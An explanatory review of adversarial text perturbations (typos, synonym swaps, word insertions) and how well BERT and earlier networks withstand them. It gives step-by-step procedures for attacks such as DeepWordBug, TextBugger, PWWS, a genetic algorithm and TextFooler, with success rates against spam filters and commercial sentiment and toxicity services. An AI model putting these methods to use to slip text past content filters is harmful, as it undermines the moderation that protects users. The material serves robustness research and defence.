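# Why character edits, synonym swaps and word insertions work less well against large pre-trained language models

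## What are these perturbations, and how does a language model read the altered text?

A perturbation is a change to an input text that should not change the correct answer. For example, a favourable film review with one misspelled word is still favourable, and a program that classifies reviews should still label it so. From about 2017, researchers showed that neural networks often made mistakes on perturbed text, even when the changes followed simple rules such as swapping two letters, replacing a word with a synonym, or adding or deleting a word. Changes made by fixed rules like these are called heuristic perturbations. In 2018, Google released BERT, a network trained on 3.3 billion words of ordinary text before being trained for tasks such as classifying reviews. Models like BERT handled many of these edits better than earlier networks did. The size of the improvement depends a good deal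 on the kind of edit and on whether it is random or chosen by an attacker.

### Three edits to one film review

*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020), a study of BERT and spelling mistakes, shows a line from a favourable film review next to a copy with typing errors. Of the examples below, only the character edit comes from that paper. The synonym swap and the word insertion are illustrations.

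| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature |
| Character edit | that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human natuee |
| Synonym swap | that loves its characters and communicates something rather lovely about human nature |
| Word insertion | that really loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature |

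No human reader would change the verdict over any of these. If a model does, the altered line is an adversarial example: an altered input that makes the model err although its correct answer has not changed. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state this as two conditions. Write F for the model, X for a text and X_adv for its altered version. Then

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

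where Sim is a score between 0 and 1 for how alike the two texts are in meaning and grammar, and ε is a minimum that the experimenter sets. A computer can check the change of label exactly. The similarity score only stands in for human judgement, and here text is harder than images, where an attacker can alter pixels so slightly that nobody notices. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Their own opening example is about as slight as a change to a text can be. Adding an "s" to "film" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" reversed a BERT model's verdict, but anyone can see the "s".

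The same edits can be used for data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training reviews, each with the label of its original, to get a larger and more varied training set with almost no effort. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for both attacks and augmentation, divides an attack into a goal (usually a wrong label), constraints on which edits are acceptable, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that queries the model and keeps the promising ones. Augmentation needs only the transformation and the constraints. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) swapped, dropped, inserted and mistyped letters inside words to attack sentiment classifiers. They also doubled the training set with copies randomly edited in the same ways, hoping to make the classifiers more robust.

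### Edits by chance and edits by search

A random perturbation is an edit whose position and form are chosen by chance, without using the model. An attacker can instead search for a perturbation by testing candidate edits on the model or inspecting its internals, then keeping whichever does the most harm. Results for the two can differ so widely that a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of edit was used.

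Pruthi and colleagues give a formula for the searched case. The robustness of a classifier C against an adversary A is

R = E_s [ min over s′ in A(s) of 1[C(s′) = y] ].

Here s is a sentence with correct label y, and A(s) is the set of edited versions that the rules permit. The term 1[C(s′) = y] equals 1 if the classifier labels the edited version correctly and 0 otherwise, and E_s averages over sentences. Because of the minimum, a sentence scores 0 if even one permitted edit causes an error. Accuracy under random edits uses an average over A(s) instead. If 4 of a review's 200 permitted one-letter edits cause an error, the classifier is correct on 98% of random edits, but an exhaustive search always finds an edit that causes an error.

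Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, compared the effects of random and targeted typos on BERT, using sentences from film reviews. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text and 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word. It fell to 69.0% when they put the typo in the word with the largest gradient, a measure of how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. With the typo in the word with the smallest gradient, accuracy was 91.7%. Targeting made the most difference when there were few typos. With seven typos per sentence, accuracy was slightly lower for random placement (51.6%) than for targeted placement (53.0%).

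An attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and parameters, to compute gradients. Under black-box access, as Jin and colleagues define it, the attacker can only submit texts and see the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. This is often enough for an attack, and their own black-box method, which swaps synonyms, needed 166 queries on average against BERT for film reviews averaging 20 words. Random perturbations require no access, so they fairly represent ordinary typing mistakes, while perturbations found by search represent the edits of a spammer who keeps rewording a message until the filter lets it through.

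### Fixed word vectors and pre-trained Transformers

A neural network calculates with numbers, so words must first be turned into numbers. Before BERT, networks usually looked up each word in a table that held one vector (a list of numbers) per word, with similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. The older networks in Jin and colleagues' comparison used a published table called GloVe, with 200 numbers per word, derived from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text. Two network designs were commonly built on top of such a table.

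A convolutional network slides filters along the text. Each filter covers a short window, three to five words wide in this comparison, and responds to a particular pattern of words. The network keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the text, and computes the label from those responses.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one word at a time and updates a running summary. Learned gates control what the summary keeps and drops. A bidirectional LSTM makes one pass from each end of the text and joins the two summaries.

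The table supplies the same vector for "cold" in "a cold performance" and in "a cold beer". The network above it can combine that vector with its neighbours, but it has to learn how from the labelled examples of a single task, and the smallest dataset in the comparison had only about 9,000 training reviews. A Transformer, the design behind BERT, is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention recalculates every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. After twelve such layers in the standard BERT model, the vector at "cold" reflects the sentence around it and is called a contextual representation.

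The older networks therefore had some pre-training too, but only in the word table. BERT pre-trains all its layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two steps. In pre-training, the model works through 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original tokens. It also has to predict whether one passage follows another in the original text. Neither task requires human labels. In fine-tuning, the researcher adds a small output layer and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples of one task. For a two-way choice such as favourable or unfavourable, the new layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million pre-trained parameters. Fine-tuning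 took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

Fine-tuned BERT and an LSTM on GloVe vectors differ in several ways besides pre-training, including network size, architecture and how they split up words. If BERT is more robust to the perturbations, pre-training is therefore only one possible reason.

BERT is an encoder, so each token's vector draws on the words to its left and right. GPT-type models are decoders, in which each token's vector draws only on earlier tokens. They are pre-trained to predict the next token, which allows them to write. Words after a misspelling can therefore help determine the vector at that position in an encoder but not in a decoder, where any repair from later context has to happen at later positions. People also tend to fine-tune an encoder for one job, whereas they commonly give a large decoder instructions in plain language,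 with no task-specific training.

Encoders are still widely used. The standard BERT model had 90 million downloads in March 2025, so robustness results for it apply to a model that people still use. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same recipe except for attention and training objective. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text.

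### From letters to tokens

A model that works with whole words has a numbered list of words, its vocabulary, and maps every string outside that list to one "unknown" symbol. The misspellings "natuee", "ntaure" and "natrue" all become "unknown", which removes the meaning of "nature" from the input. But as Pruthi and colleagues note, an attacker gains little by trying a second misspelling, because the model receives the same input again.

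BERT and its successors mostly use subword tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary. The algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes (roughly one per letter in English), then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. To encode new text, it splits the text into bytes and applies the learned merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens.

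BERT's own tokenizer, WordPiece, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It cuts up an unlisted word by taking the longest listed piece that matches from the left, then doing the same with the remainder. Kumar and colleagues printed its actual output for the film review. "Nature" is a single token. "Natuee" is not in the vocabulary, and the longest listed beginning is "nat". That leaves "uee", from which the tokenizer takes "ue" and then "e". The result is

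nat, ##ue, ##e

where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. This is fragmentation: a misspelled word splits into more, and rarer, tokens than the correct word has. The full noisy copy of the line contains four typos, and its length grows from 13 tokens to 17. One of the typos turns "rather" into "rathee", which comes out as "rat" and "##hee", so the review now has a rat in it.

Correctly spelled words can also be split into informative tokens, as when "communicates" becomes "communicate" and "##s", so splitting alone does not indicate a problem. Some typos don't cause a split. For example, "abd", a typo for "and", stayed whole because that string is in the vocabulary. A synonym swap or insertion that uses a common word usually introduces an ordinary token and leaves the neighbouring words intact.

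How a word is split also depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists three splits of "doctro", a mistyped "doctor": "doct, ro" from the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "do, ct, ro" from Meta's Llama 3.2, and "doc, ##tro" from multilingual BERT. The paper adds that a tokenizer built from web text full of "teh" is more likely to have a token for that typo.

### Counting the damage

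Most experiments that search for error-causing edits report one of two figures. After-attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still answers correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the attack turns into errors, and experimenters usually attack only inputs that the model first answered correctly.

If a newer model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack turns 45 of those into errors, its after-attack accuracy is 45% and the attack's success rate is 45/90, or 50%. If an older model labels 80 correctly and the attack turns 36 of those into errors, its after-attack accuracy is 44% and the success rate is 36/80, or 45%. The newer model looks more robust by after-attack accuracy but less robust by success rate, because it labeled more reviews correctly before the attack. Comparing BERT with its predecessors therefore also requires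 each model's clean accuracy, which makes it possible to calculate either measure from the other.

The perturbation rate, the share of units altered, causes more confusion, because the units may be characters, words or tokens. Suppose each character has a 5% chance of alteration, independently of the rest. A five-letter word escapes with probability 0.95^5 = 0.774, so the chance that at least one of its letters changes is

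1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226.

Altering 5% of characters therefore changes about 23% of five-letter words and about 40% of ten-letter words. The film review roughly fits this pattern, since its four typos alter 5% of the letters but a third of the words (4 of 12). To change only 5% of five-letter words, an experimenter would have to alter about 1% of characters. So when a chart compares "5% character noise" with "5% synonym swaps", the character noise changes many more words.

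In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) applied random noise at a rate of 10%, per character in one condition and per word in the other. At that rate, character noise reaches about 41% of five-letter words, while word deletion removes 10%. The gap is wider when counted in tokens, because one character substitution changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7.

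## How do the early rule-based methods work?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers wrote rules for altering text and tested them on the networks of the day, mostly convolutional networks and LSTMs that took in whole words or single letters. Most of these methods have two stages. The attacker finds the words that matter most to the model's answer, then makes small changes to them. This worked because the networks' predictions depended mostly on a few surface features, such as the exact string "terrible". Once an edit removed those features, the rest of the text did little to keep the answer right. Later experiments on BERT reuse several of these methods.

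### Misspelling nearly every word

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, skipped the search for important words. They misspelled most of the words in a text, without consulting the model, and measured how far translation quality fell. Four of their edits follow rules, which they illustrate with the word "noise":

| Edit | Rule | Result |
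|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last alone | nosie |
| Middle shuffle | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Full shuffle | Shuffle all letters | iones |
| Keyboard typo | Replace one letter with a neighbouring key | noide |

The swap and the middle shuffle skip words of fewer than four letters. Otherwise every word gets one edit.

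The fifth kind of noise is natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk collected misspellings from the revision history of French Wikipedia, from German Wikipedia revisions and language learners' texts, and from essays by non-native writers of Czech. They put these into lookup tables of words and their recorded misspellings. To corrupt a text, they replaced every word that had an entry with one of its misspellings, chosen at random if there were several. The tables covered between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts.

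The experiments used three systems that translate into English. The first, char2char, works letter by letter. The second, charCNN, uses convolutional filters to build a vector for each word from its letters, then processes the vectors with LSTM layers. The third, Nematus, uses subword tokens from byte-pair encoding. The scores below are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

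| Source language and system | Clean | Adjacent swap | Middle shuffle | Full shuffle | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

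Natural errors did the least damage, but they altered only about half of the words, while the keyboard rule put a typo in every word. The table therefore doesn't show that real misspellings are easier to translate.

Like BERT, Nematus uses subword tokens, but it learned from translation data, without BERT's kind of general language pre-training. With one wrong key per word, its Czech score fell from 29.65 to 1.41, the largest fall of the three systems. The systems had different training data, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, such a large fall suggests that subword tokens alone don't protect a model.

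People handle this sort of text much better than translation models do. Belinkov and Bisk gave a scrambled German sentence to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble. Char2char translated the same sentence into repetitive text about the important features of "Cambridge Universtte". Natural errors cut Google Translate's French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker for each error raised it only to 21.4. In Czech, where the spell-checker often listed many possible word forms, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

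Another experiment shows how much the systems depended on letter order. Belinkov and Bisk built a variant of charCNN that represents a word by the plain average of its letters' vectors. Shuffling the letters doesn't change the average, so the variant scored 34.26 on French with or without scrambled words. On clean text, that was about 8 points lower than the standard charCNN. The variant scored only 4.27 on keyboard typos, because a wrong letter does change the average.

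### Misspelling only the important words

An attacker who wants a wrong label, and wants people to go on reading the text, can't afford to misspell everything. DeepWordBug, the method that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced, spends a fixed budget of letter edits where they count most. It has three steps:

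1. Give every word an importance score by querying the model.
2. Sort the words from most to least important.
3. Misspell them in that order until the budget runs out.

Gao and colleagues offer several ways to do the scoring. Write F for the model's confidence in its original answer, and take the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". Then

replace-one score = F(This is definitely my favorite restaurant) − F(This is definitely my [unknown] restaurant)

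head score = F(This is definitely my favorite) − F(This is definitely my)

tail score = F(favorite restaurant) − F(restaurant).

The head score measures what the word adds to the text before it, and the tail score measures what it adds to the text after it. The combined score is the head score plus a constant times the tail score. The method misspells the word crudely, by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting a random letter.

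With a budget of 30 edits, an attack using the tail score removed 68% of a bidirectional LSTM's original accuracy, averaged over eight datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions and spam. Misspelling randomly chosen words removed 7%. But 30 edits is a large budget for short texts. News items in one dataset averaged 41 words, so the attack could change nearly three quarters of the words in an item of average length. The spam dataset is a fairer demonstration, because its emails averaged 190 words and the attack changed about 16% of the words. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 96.4% to 25.8%, compared with 67.8% when the words were chosen at random.

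These results occur because a word-based LSTM maps misspelled words to "unknown", so changing one letter is enough to remove the original word from the model's input. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that neither the kind of misspelling, of the four they tried, nor the size of the dictionary, from 5,000 to 20,000 words, made much difference.

But marking a word as "unknown" can itself favor one label. In the spam dataset, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam, so misspelling tended to push an email towards the spam label. That helps someone who wants a legitimate email blocked but hinders a spammer.

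The explanation doesn't cover the other network they attacked, a convolutional network that takes in single letters and has no dictionary. Its accuracy still fell by almost 49% on average with the replace-one score, compared with 11% for random choice. Letter-level input gave only partial protection against misspellings here, although it had looked like a solution.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, added a choice between edits. Their attack tries five on each important word. For "foolish", they are a space inside the word ("f oolish"), a deleted letter ("folish"), a swap ("fooilsh"), a lookalike character ("fo0lish") and a word with a nearby vector ("silly"). When the attacker can only query the model, the procedure runs as follows:

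1. Submit each sentence separately, discard those whose label differs from the whole document's, and rank the others by the model's confidence.
2. In the top sentence, delete each word in turn and rank the words by how far confidence falls.
3. Try the five edits on the top word and keep the one that lowers confidence most.
4. Give up if a separate program scores the new text at 0.8 or less for similarity to the original. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

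An attacker with access to the model's internals can rank the words by gradient instead. HotFlip, from the same period, also uses gradients to choose the letter change.

Li and colleagues tested the gradient version against an LSTM on long film reviews. It succeeded on 86.7% of them while changing 6.9% of the words, whereas altering a random 10% of the words succeeded on 0.8%. Against a convolutional network, it succeeded on 90.5% while changing 4.2% of the words. The query-only version succeeded on every review they tried against Amazon's commercial sentiment service. It changed 1.2% of the words on average, or two or three words in a review of about 216. The success rate was lower, at 60.1%, against Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity.

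Human readers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label and labelled 95.5% of the unaltered texts correctly, so the edits seldom made the correct label harder to recognise. Some edits were very small. The successful attack on one review included changing "no" to "No", which probably worked because the word table held a separate vector for each.

The obvious defence against spelling errors is to correct the text first. Microsoft's spell-checker cut the attack's success rate on Amazon's service from 100% to 20.8%. Gao and colleagues' swaps reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 88% to 15%, and an automatic corrector brought it back up to 77%. Deleting two letters from each chosen word kept accuracy at 34% despite the corrector, but it also made the text harder for people to read.

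### Swapping synonyms

A spell-checker can't detect a swap if the replacement is a correctly spelled word. In tests by Li and colleagues, a spell-checker reversed fewer than 10% of the word substitutions. Several methods therefore use only synonyms, including Jin and colleagues' TextFooler. The two older methods described below differ mainly in how they choose a combination of swaps.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) rank all possible swaps once and then apply them in order. P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

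1. List the synonyms of each word in WordNet, a large lexical database. For a name, add a common name of the same type that doesn't occur in texts with the correct label.
2. Try each candidate in place and keep the one that lowers P most. Call the fall ΔP.
3. Replace the original word with "unknown" and record how far P falls. This is the word's saliency, S.
4. Compute a score for word i,

 H_i = [e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)] × ΔP_i,

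 where the sum runs over all the words in the text.
5. Make the swaps in descending order of H until the label changes.

The fraction in step 4 turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. To illustrate the ranking, we can treat three words from the film review in the previous section as the whole text and use invented figures. The classifier starts at P = 0.95 for "favourable".

| Swap | P with word unknown | S | P after swap | ΔP | Weight | H |
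|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful → lovely | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.396 | 0.040 |
| loves → enjoys | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.324 | 0.081 |
| rather → kinda | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.279 | 0.075 |

"Beautiful" has the highest saliency, but it ranks last because its best synonym is nearly as favourable, so the swap barely lowers P. "Rather" has the largest ΔP, but weighting by saliency moves "loves" ahead of it. The attack replaces "loves", checks the label, and then replaces "rather". If the two falls in P added up, P would be 0.43 and the review would be classified as unfavourable without replacing "beautiful".

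The weights vary fairly little. If blanking a word never raises P, all saliencies lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The ranking therefore depends mostly on ΔP, and saliency mainly affects the order of words with similar ΔP.

On long film reviews, the method cut a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by replacing 3.4% of the words, or about 11 per review. It cut a word-based convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5%. The method worked less well on topic classification. A character-based convolutional network's accuracy on news fell from 89.7% to 56.3% with 18.9% of the words replaced, and an LSTM's accuracy on questions fell from 92.0% to 53.0% with 35.1% replaced. Presumably many words in a news item indicate its topic, so an attacker has to replace more of them.

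The random baseline in this study also cut the LSTM's accuracy on film reviews sharply, to 37.8%. It isn't comparable with the random baselines above, because Ren and colleagues kept swapping randomly chosen synonyms until the label changed, which is a form of search even if each step is random.

Some attacks succeeded by changing a single word. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the classifier's output for one review from 96.7% favourable to 74.8% unfavourable. In another example, the attack replaced a hostile reviewer's score of "1/10" with "7", and the classifier then labelled the review favourable. That label may not have been a mistake, because the new score could make the review itself more favourable.

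*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out a drawback of the fixed ranking. Making the three top-ranked swaps together may fail where making only the first and third would have worked. A method that only moves down the list never tests that pair, so it goes on to replace more words than it needs to.

A genetic algorithm can test such combinations. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keep a population of 60 altered copies of a review and improve it over as many as 20 generations. Their basic operation changes one word in one copy:

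1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in a table of GloVe vectors and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours within a set distance.
3. Keep the four that a separate language model rates as most likely in that context.
4. Query the classifier with each, and keep the word that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

Ordinary GloVe vectors would work poorly in the second step. Yang and colleagues note that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" as well as "pricey", because "expensive" and "cheaper" occur in similar contexts. Alzantot and colleagues adjusted their vectors beforehand to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

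The algorithm applies the operation 60 times to the original review to get the first generation, then repeats a cycle. It scores every copy by the probability of the wrong label, and it stops if the best copy already has that label. Otherwise it carries the best copy over unchanged and fills the other 59 places in three steps:

1. Selection: draw two parents at random, with chances proportional to their scores. A copy at 0.30 is three times as likely to become a parent as a copy at 0.10.
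2. Crossover: build a child by taking each word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
3. Mutation: apply the one-word operation to the child.

Suppose one parent has "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other has "terrible acting, horrific plot". A quarter of their children will have "horrific" in both places. Crossover thus combines swaps that the algorithm found separately, and selection favours the combinations that work.

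Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 90% accuracy on film reviews and allowed changes to at most 20% of the words. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the one-word operation greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19%, so combining swaps made a large difference. The drawback is that an attack that runs for all 20 generations can need about 6,000 queries with these settings.

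They also attacked a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence described a runner who "strives for the finish line", and the model correctly answered that the second, in which a runner wants to head for the finish line, followed from it. Changing "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence changed the answer to "contradiction". The attack succeeded 70% of the time, although the sentences it could change averaged only nine words. This model adds up the word vectors in each sentence before comparing the two sentences, so a word's neighbours don't affect its vector.

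The method is still in use. *TextAttack* includes it with the same population size and number of generations, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses the same cycle of selection, crossover and mutation.

### Inserting and removing words

The earliest of these attacks did much of its work by adding words. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, studied a letter-based convolutional network that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as companies, buildings and films. They looked for phrases that the network associated with each class:

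1. In each training text, compute the gradient at every letter and mark the 50 letters where it is largest.
2. Mark every word that contains at least three of those letters, and join neighbouring marked words into phrases.
3. For each class, count how often each phrase comes up. The most frequent ones are the phrases to insert.
4. Mark the text under attack in the same way, to find where to insert, misspell or delete.

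The top phrase for buildings was "historic". Liang and colleagues inserted it before "principal stock exchange" in an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange. This changed the network's classification from company, with 99.7% confidence, to building, with 88.6% confidence. Misspelling "film" as "flim" made the network classify a film as a company with 99.0% confidence. Removing a word had less effect. Deleting "British" from an entry on a British television series lowered the confidence in "film" from 95.5% to 60.5% but didn't change the label.

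An attacker without access to the model's gradients can replace one word at a time with spaces and measure how the model's confidence changes. Blanking "television" in that entry lowered the confidence by 42 points, and blanking "British" lowered it by 27. About 80% of the class phrases that Liang and colleagues found this way matched those they found using gradients.

They made the final edits by hand, which took about 15 minutes per text. They report 26 finished examples on the encyclopedia data but no success rate, so the results show that such edits exist but not how often an attacker would find one. Some of the insertions are also arguably not harmless. To get a light aircraft classified as a film, they added a made-up sentence saying it had appeared in an American romantic movie. The entry is still about an aircraft, but it now contains a falsehood. Other researchers were adding whole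 distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages at about the same time.

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the choice between removing, inserting and replacing. They rank words by their contribution to the label, which is roughly how far the label's probability falls when the word is absent and which they estimate from gradients. Then they work down the list:

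1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, remove it.
2. Otherwise, choose the candidate that supports the current label least. The candidates are synonyms, typos that happen to be real words (such as "god" for "good"), and keywords from the film's genre.
3. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of it. If not, replace the word.
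4. Stop when the label changes.

The genre keywords are words whose meaning depends on the kind of film. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy but an insult to a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre treats it as praise everywhere, so adding the word to a negative review of a horror film can make the classifier label the review positive.

The attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 57.3% without genre keywords and to 32.6% with them. On a second task, predicting Twitter users' gender, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.1%. Neither classifier was strong before the attack. Both took word counts as input, so they had no information about word order and could not identify what an adverb modified.

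The rules also allow edits that change the meaning of the text. One favourable review calls a vampire film "a real winner", which the attack changed to "a real whiner". The new word is correctly spelled and looks much like the original, but it reverses the compliment.

Easy Data Augmentation, a well-known recipe from 2019, uses similar word edits at random to produce extra training examples.

### Why so few edits were enough

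It was reasonable for the networks to rely on a few words. Those that Li and colleagues' attack picked out in negative reviews included "awful", "worst" and "terrible", which a person would pick too. But the networks tied this evidence to exact spellings. A person who reads "terrib1e" still recognises the word, and could often infer the verdict from the rest of the review anyway. A word-based network lost the word entirely and had learned too little from the remaining text to compensate.

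"Historic" is different because it doesn't mean "building". It only appeared often in entries about buildings, yet the network gave it more weight than a whole paragraph about a stock exchange. The damage in translation came from a similar dependence on exact letter patterns, and it was spread over the whole text because most words contribute something to the output.

Training on altered text gave mixed results, which suggests that the networks' errors were not due only to a lack of such edits in their training data. Gao and colleagues raised accuracy on their misspelled texts from about 12% to 62%. After similar training, Li and colleagues' LSTM misclassified 11.6% of the altered film reviews, whereas the original attack had succeeded on 86.7%. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their synonym attacks to the training set. The new model classified nearly all of them correctly but was no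 more robust on the test set.

When Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on one kind of noise at a time, its learning was narrow. After training on fully shuffled French words, it scored 39.7 on full shuffles and 39.5 on adjacent swaps, close to the 42.5 it had originally scored on clean text. But it scored 3.1 on keyboard typos, worse than before the training. Training on a mixture of full shuffles, keyboard typos and natural errors raised the score on every kind of noise above 31, but lowered the clean-text score by about 6 points.

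Training on rule-made errors, in any combination, helped little with real ones. The best combination scored 18.7 on natural French errors, compared with 17.4 for the system trained on clean text. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors, they found that a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. None of their four rules produces phonetic misspellings or omits letters.

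## Did BERT and its successors resist these edits better than older networks?

In most side-by-side tests, BERT and its successors kept more of their accuracy than older networks did. The margin ranged from large to none, and in a few tests an older design lost less accuracy. Most of these comparisons date from 2019 to 2022. They cover BERT and two close relatives: RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's design but pre-trains on more text, and XLNet, which learns to predict tokens in a shuffled order. People now use far larger models for many of the same tasks.

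### TextFooler against old and new networks

TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack that Jin and colleagues built, starts by ranking the words. Like Li and colleagues' query-only attack, it deletes each word in turn and scores the word by how far the model's confidence in its original label falls. If the deletion changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new one. Write X for the text, w for the word, and F_Y and F_Z for the model's confidence in the original label Y and the new label Z. The score in that case is

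I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)].

Suppose a classifier with two labels is 95% confident that a review is favourable. If deleting "beautiful" lowers this confidence to 70%, the word scores 0.25. If deleting it lowers the confidence to 40%, the label changes and the word scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Words whose deletion alone changes the label therefore rank much higher. The attack ignores very common words such as "the" and "when".

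It then works down the list and looks for a replacement for each word:

1. Collect up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours, using synonym-adjusted word vectors like those in the genetic algorithm. Leave out any neighbour with a similarity below 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1.
2. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if a separate program finds the new text too unlike the old one.
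4. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

One film review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed an LSTM's classification of the review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Later researchers questioned how many of TextFooler's rewrites keep the original meaning, so the figures below may overstate the number of real errors.

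Jin and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack, and the average number of queries per text.

| Dataset (average length) | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT | Queries, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews (215 words) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 524, 666, 1,134 |
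| MR, one-sentence film reviews (20 words) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 123, 126, 166 |
| Yelp, business reviews (152 words) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 487, 629, 827 |
| AG, news topics (43 words) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 228, 273, 357 |
| Fake news detection (885 words) | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 3,367, 3,343, 4,403 |

BERT had the highest after-attack accuracy on all five datasets. The attack needed 70% more queries against BERT than against the LSTM on IMDB, and about 30% more on the other datasets. It also had to change slightly more of the text, about 13 words in an IMDB review compared with 11 for the LSTM. But an automated attack can easily make a few hundred extra queries, and this one still succeeded on 80% to 93% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly.

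BERT's advantage varied by dataset. The attack's success rate was 15 percentage points lower against BERT than against the LSTM on IMDB, but only 2 points lower on fake news. All three networks kept more accuracy on fake news than on most of the other datasets, because the attack could easily make a real article look fake but had trouble making a fake one look real.

BERT lost its advantage on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, while two older LSTM-based systems, InferSent and ESIM, ended at 3.5% and 5.1%. The attacked texts averaged eight words, and changing one or two of them was usually enough to cause an error. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind, BERT ended at 9.6%, InferSent at 6.7% and ESIM at 7.7%.

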